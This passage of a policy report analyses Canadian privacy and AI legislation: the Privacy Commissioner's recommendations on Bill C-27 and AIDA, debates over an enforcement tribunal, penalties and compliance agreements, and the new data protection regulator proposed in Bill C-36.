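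The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) wrote to the committee again on 28 November about the AIDA amendments, almost six weeks after Dufresne's second appearance. The amended text in Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023) still limits harm to physical or psychological injury, property damage and economic loss, so the gap Dufresne had described would have remained.

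In the briefing notes, the OPC also questioned the independence of the AI and Data Commissioner, who would have been a senior official in the industry department. The OPC saw a risk of a "real or perceived conflict" because that department promotes the AI industry. It saw Champagne's offer to strengthen confidence in the official's independence as a positive step. Dufresne did not mention this risk in either opening statement or in his answers on 19 October.

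### Civil society's criticism

One critic, whose committee testimony is on openparliament.ca, said outright that the AI and Data Commissioner would not be independent because the minister would choose the official and decide which powers to delegate. The critic also thought the definition of harm was so focused on individuals that it left the law "effectively toothless". Another witness wanted the definition to cover harm to democracy and cited Cambridge Analytica, the political consulting firm that used Facebook data to target voters.

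According to The Logic's *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa's AI law still needs work*, critics also wanted AIDA to address collective harms and workers' rights. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association made 23 recommendations on the bill. Law360's *Civil liberties groups express fundamental rights concerns over proposed AI legislation* reported that the association wanted stronger protection for privacy and equality, including in AIDA.

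These critics wanted a different AI law, whereas Dufresne mostly wanted a privacy law that could work alongside the government's proposed one. His approach was easier to adopt, but it could not address all of their concerns. When Perkins asked him about companies that sort customers into groups, Dufresne acknowledged that AI can draw conclusions about groups even from anonymized data, and said that impact assessments would help. But the CPPA did not apply to anonymized data, so a company that used only that kind of data might not have had to do an assessment. Covering harms to groups would have required changes to AIDA.

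### AI in Bill C-36

Bill C-36 has no replacement for AIDA. According to DLA Piper, the government had signalled before the bill, in a national strategy called *AI for All*, that it would address AI risks through targeted legislation. A separate online safety bill, Bill C-34, covers some chatbots. But neither bill has a general equivalent of AIDA's section 8, so a company with a risky hiring or lending system would have no comparable duty to look for non-privacy harms.

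The new bill does require privacy impact assessments, which Dufresne welcomed in June 2026. According to Gowling WLG, a company would need one before it sends personal information outside Canada and before it relies on the "legitimate interest" exception to consent. The company would have to give the regulator either assessment on request.

This duty differs considerably from recommendation 6 because it doesn't depend on whether the project is high-risk. A lender that had its customers' consent and kept their data in Canada could introduce an AI system without an assessment, but a small shop that sent a harmless customer list abroad would apparently need one. Dufresne had wanted to avoid that sort of burden.

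Bill C-36 moves away from recommendation 8 on explanations. A company would have to explain a prediction, recommendation or decision only if it could have "a legal or similarly significant effect" on the person. Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36* describes this threshold as narrower than "significant impact". The bill keeps the requirement to publish a general account, according to WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada's Federal Private Sector Privacy Law*.

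The new threshold closely resembles one in the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions. The GDPR's preamble gives the refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision that meets it. A Canadian loan applicant would therefore probably qualify for an explanation, but the news reader probably would not. The lender would have to tell the applicant what type of personal information it used, where the information came from and which factors mattered most.

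Personalized pricing is a harder case. The government has named "inappropriate surveillance pricing" as an unfair use of data that the bill should address, but a shopper who pays a few dollars more may not have suffered a "similarly significant" effect. The consent rules might protect her more, since Gowling WLG reads the bill as effectively requiring express consent when a company uses personal information to influence people's behaviour, including through personalized prices.

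Section 63(6) of the bill does include a version of the right to contest, which would let a person make written representations to an employee who can review the automated decision. Osler's *The Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill C-36)* (2026) lists this among the changes from Bill C-27. The provision resembles Quebec's rule and would give the loan applicant something none of Dufresne's 15 recommendations offered, although a right to make representations is weaker than a right to a new decision. Dufresne did not mention automated decisions in his first statement on the bill, but he promised to send Parliament further recommendations.

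## Who should enforce the law, and with what powers?

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada described a long route under Bill C-27 for a company that fought its case to the end:

1. The Commissioner investigates and then holds an inquiry, a more formal proceeding. He makes findings, and can issue an order and recommend a penalty.
2. The Tribunal decides on the penalty. It also hears appeals against his findings and orders, from the company or from the person who complained.
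3. The Federal Court reviews the Tribunal's decision if either side asks it to.
4. The Federal Court of Appeal hears an appeal from that ruling.
5. The Supreme Court of Canada hears a final appeal, if it grants leave.

Every recommended penalty would have gone to the Tribunal, even if nobody appealed. Dufresne called the Tribunal "a fourth layer of review" and said it would make cases longer and more expensive than they are under the usual models abroad and in the provinces. He gave no estimate of the extra time or cost in his submission.

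In Recommendation 13, the Commissioner offered Parliament two ways to remove a level of review. It could keep the Tribunal but send challenges to its decisions straight to the Federal Court of Appeal. Or it could drop the Tribunal, let the Commissioner impose fines himself, and have the Federal Court review his decisions. The main difference was whether a separate body or the regulator that had investigated the company would set the fine.

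### Investigator and judge

David Fraser, a privacy lawyer who thought PIPEDA worked well, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 24 October 2023 that the Commissioner risked becoming "the privacy police, the privacy judge and the privacy executioner", as well as an advocate and educator. He wanted a model like the one for traffic tickets, in which a police officer can write a ticket but has to prove the case to someone impartial if the driver disputes it.

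Fraser would have accepted the Federal Court as the independent decision-maker instead of the Tribunal, and he worried that staffing a new tribunal would delay the law by years. Adam Kardash, speaking for himself, was "fully in favour" of the Tribunal because large companies could face penalties of hundreds of millions of dollars.

The Canadian Bar Association's privacy section also supported the Tribunal in *Bill C-27, Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022). It warned that the CPPA would make the OPC an adviser, complainant, investigator and adjudicator at once. It wanted the OPC to separate these roles internally, but did not ask Parliament to remove any of them. It also wanted the OPC to adopt rules, after public consultation, that would let a company see the evidence against it, call witnesses and challenge the OPC's case. And it argued that companies should not need the Tribunal's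 permission to appeal interim orders, which the Commissioner could issue before a case was finished.

Daniel Therrien, the former Commissioner, answered that he knew of no other privacy regime with such a tribunal. He said that elsewhere the data protection authority makes orders and sets fines, and courts review its decisions. He also saw a problem for joint investigations. Quebec's regulator can impose its own fines, so after a joint investigation it could act while the OPC was still waiting for the Tribunal.

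Éloïse Gratton, who advises large companies, had doubts about the Tribunal too. Businesses could informally ask the OPC for its view of a new product, and she feared a tribunal might damage that relationship. She also thought it would add risk for companies trying to apply flexible rules.

Therrien's examples show that a regulator with all these powers can function, but not whether it gives companies as fair a hearing as a separate tribunal would. Fraser had Canadian examples of his own in human rights and competition law, which both separate the body that brings cases from the tribunal that decides them. A better answer to Fraser is that some provincial and territorial commissioners with order-making powers employ professional adjudicators who work independently of the commissioner and the investigators, according to briefing notes from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC).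 The OPC expected to need some restructuring for similar reasons.

That arrangement would have met much of the bar association's concern, but the CPPA did not require it and would have let the Commissioner write the rules for his own inquiries. Dufresne also did not specify whether the Federal Court would reconsider a fine in full or only check that his decision was lawful and reasonable, which would matter a great deal to a company facing the maximum fine. As a compromise, Fraser suggested requiring an independent decision-maker only for penalties above a certain amount. This would have kept ordinary cases quick and given companies more protection in the few cases where they had the most to lose.

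### Fines for inappropriate purposes

The maximum administrative penalty was the greater of $10 million or 3% of global revenue, so the percentage would have set the maximum for companies with more than about $333 million in revenue. A company with $10 billion in revenue could have faced a penalty of up to $300 million, although the Tribunal would have had to consider its ability to pay.

These penalties applied only to the violations listed in section 94 of the CPPA, which did not include section 12, the appropriate purposes rule. In Recommendation 4, Dufresne asked Parliament to add it to the list.

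Without that change, the Commissioner could have ordered a company to stop an inappropriate use of data, and the company could have faced prosecution if it disobeyed. But it would have paid no administrative penalty for breaking section 12 before the order. A company could have tried a questionable use of data, profited from it until the Commissioner intervened, and then stopped. The gap was especially serious because section 12 applied even when people had consented, so it might have been the main rule protecting customers who had clicked "agree" on a policy they hadn't read.

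Dufresne told the committee that the omission would set Canada's federal law apart from European and Quebec law, which both allow fines for such violations. Therrien wanted to go further and make every CPPA violation subject to penalties.

Leaving section 12 off the list protected companies that violated it deliberately as well as those that made honest mistakes. There is a reasonable argument for caution, because it is hard to predict what a "reasonable person would consider appropriate" and a company could misjudge it in good faith. But the Tribunal could have allowed for honest mistakes by imposing a small penalty or none.

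### Compliance agreements

The CPPA would have made settlements harder to reach, even though a long appeal route makes them more valuable. Under PIPEDA, the OPC can sign a compliance agreement with a company at any time. The CPPA would have allowed one only "in the course of an investigation". The OPC thought that once an inquiry began, it would have to continue to an order or a recommended penalty, even if both sides wanted to settle.

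The agreements would also have been harder to enforce. If a company breaks one now, the OPC can go directly to court. Under the CPPA, the OPC would first have had to hold an inquiry into the breach, issue an order and wait for the company to disobey it.

Recommendation 12 would have allowed agreements outside investigations and let the OPC register them with the court, giving them the force of a court order. Canada's Competition Bureau can already register its own agreements this way. Dufresne also wanted the law to state that an agreement could include a financial penalty.

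In his October 2023 letter, Champagne accepted the financial terms and proposed that agreements be final, with no appeal. He was still "carefully examining" the OPC's other requests for flexibility. His offer would have made settlements more certain, but it would not by itself have let companies settle during an inquiry.

### Working with other regulators

The CPPA gave the OPC more freedom to cooperate with foreign regulators than with Canadian ones. In Canada, the OPC could work with provincial and territorial privacy commissioners, the telecommunications regulator (CRTC) and the Competition Bureau, but the bill did not clearly allow joint investigations with the CRTC or the Competition Bureau.

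The OPC had already run into this problem when it investigated Ashley Madison, a dating website for people seeking affairs. It could share information with the US Federal Trade Commission but not with Canada's Competition Bureau. But its joint investigations with provincial commissioners, including those into Tim Hortons and the facial recognition company Clearview AI, had avoided duplicate work and given companies more consistent answers.

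Under Recommendation 15, the OPC could also have worked with bodies such as financial regulators, human rights commissions and AIDA's proposed AI and Data Commissioner. For example, if a lender's AI system misused personal information and refused loans in a biased way, the OPC and the AI and Data Commissioner could have investigated together.

A related problem, according to the OPC's briefing notes, is that the Commissioner could have told the Attorney General about a suspected offence, but confidentiality rules would usually have stopped him from giving the evidence directly to the police who would investigate it.

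### Getting cases to the regulator

PIPEDA doesn't specify whether someone can complain through a representative, but the OPC accepts such complaints if the person has consented in writing. After the government dropped Bill C-11's provision on representatives, the OPC was no longer sure it could continue this practice, a doubt that Recommendation 11 would have removed.

The OPC also wanted more freedom to investigate on its own initiative. It had started about 30 investigations without a complaint in the previous decade, but very few audits, because PIPEDA requires stronger grounds for an audit. It often had to rely on journalists to uncover enough evidence to begin. Therrien told the committee that consumers can't complain about practices they don't know exist, and he recommended audits that require no prior suspicion. Dufresne included this proposal in his appendix but not among his 15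 recommendations.

Recommendation 14 would have given companies seven days to report a data breach, counted from when they learned of it. A company that took four months to notice an intruder could still have complied by reporting the breach within a week of noticing it. The new deadline would have reduced delays in reporting but not in detection, and the OPC's 40% figure for late reports doesn't separate the two.

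Dufresne also wanted service providers to report breaches directly to the OPC. If hackers broke into a payroll company, for example, the CPPA would have required it to notify only the employers it worked for. Each employer would have had to report a breach it had not seen and might not understand. Under his proposal, the payroll company would also have reported the breach to the OPC and listed the employers it had notified.

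Another deadline could have blocked prosecutions. Prosecutors normally have 12 months to bring charges for less serious "summary" offences, but an OPC investigation can take longer. Dufresne asked for a way to extend the deadline. Quebec had already adopted a five-year limit for its private-sector privacy law.

### The OPC's budget

Budget 2023 gave the OPC $15 million over five years to prepare for and begin enforcing the proposed Act: $2 million in the first year, $4 million in each of the next two, then $3 million and $2 million.

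The OPC estimated that it needed about $25 million in additional funding, excluding employee benefits, to cover both Bill C-27 and existing shortfalls. The $15 million in the budget was temporary, whereas the OPC compared its estimate with its permanent funding, which it said was less than half of what it needed. Subtracting $15 million from $25 million therefore does not give the funding gap. The OPC did not state in the briefing notes whether the $25 million was an annual figure.

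The funding shortfall somewhat weakens Dufresne's argument about speed. Removing the Tribunal would have shortened appeals, but an underfunded OPC could still have taken a long time to finish its own investigations and inquiries.

### A new regulator in Bill C-36

Bill C-36 drops the Tribunal and lets one regulator issue both orders and fines. Dufresne had told the committee in 2023 that this was the most common model in comparable jurisdictions. But the bill gives these powers to the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada ("the new Commission") and leaves the OPC responsible only for the Privacy Act, which covers the federal government.

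Cabinet would appoint the new Commission's five members, and setting it up would take about 18 months, according to The Canadian Press' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work* (2026). The Commission could impose fines of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, rising to $25 million or 5% for the most serious offences, such as obstructing its work. It would also enforce Bill C-34, the online safety bill, which would restrict social media for children under 16 and regulate companies that run AI chatbots.

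Government officials said they wanted Canadians to have one place to take concerns about companies, including those about children's safety and data. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, thought the government probably saw overlaps between these issues. She also suspected it was concerned about the Privacy Commissioner's status as an independent agent of Parliament.

Combining the two jobs makes some sense, because a regulator deciding how social media companies should check users' ages has to consider how much personal information the checks collect. Taylor Owen of McGill University defended the idea of a "super-regulator", arguing that Canada may need a powerful body to regulate some of the world's largest companies.

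Michael Geist, another University of Ottawa law professor, thought the new Commission would have too much power. It would set standards for online platforms, investigate them and rule on their cases, while overseeing how organizations across the country use personal information. Heidi Tworek, a historian at the University of British Columbia, said other countries keep privacy and online safety regulators separate. Australia already had an online safety regulator when it introduced its social media ban, whereas Canada would have to build one while bringing in the new rules.

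Florian Martin-Bariteau, who holds a research chair at the University of Ottawa, supports strong regulators but called the merger a big mistake. He said that the two bills work differently and that the OPC already has an excellent reputation. David Loukidelis, who enforced British Columbia's private-sector privacy law as the province's privacy commissioner, called the change unnecessarily risky in Law Bytes' *David Loukidelis on Why Stripping Privacy Enforcement from Canada’s Privacy Commissioner*. Even Antoine Guilmain, a business lawyer who found most of the bill similar to Bill C-27, said in Canadian Lawyer's *Bill C-36 mixes the old with the new in Canada's privacy overhaul* that the change of regulator surprised him.

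The digital rights group OpenMedia is campaigning to keep enforcement with the OPC. Its *Fix Bill C-36* objects that the new Commission would report to Evan Solomon, the AI minister, who is also trying to attract foreign investment in AI. The OPC had seen a similar conflict in AIDA's plan to put the AI and Data Commissioner inside the industry department.

The objections that Fraser and the bar association raised in 2022 and 2023 still apply to the government's plan. The new Commission would still investigate companies, judge them and fine them. It would also need time to hire staff, which was one of Fraser's practical objections to the Tribunal. Unlike the Tribunal, which would have been added to an existing regulator, the new Commission would have to take over a regulator's whole private-sector caseload.

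The transfer would also split oversight of cases that involve both companies and government. In a case like Telus's supply of pandemic data to the Public Health Agency of Canada, the new Commission would oversee Telus and the OPC would oversee the agency. The two regulators would need the kind of cooperation that Dufresne requested in Recommendation 15.

In his statement of 15 June 2026, Dufresne welcomed the bill's "stronger enforcement powers" but noted that he would lose his private-sector role, without supporting or opposing that change.

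He does not appear to have published the recommendations he promised Parliament or testified on Bill C-36 by early December. His latest reported comments were about online safety. *Privacy commissioner offers support for C-34 coexisting with Senate pornography bill* (Collins, 2026) reported on 2 December that he thought the two bills could coexist.
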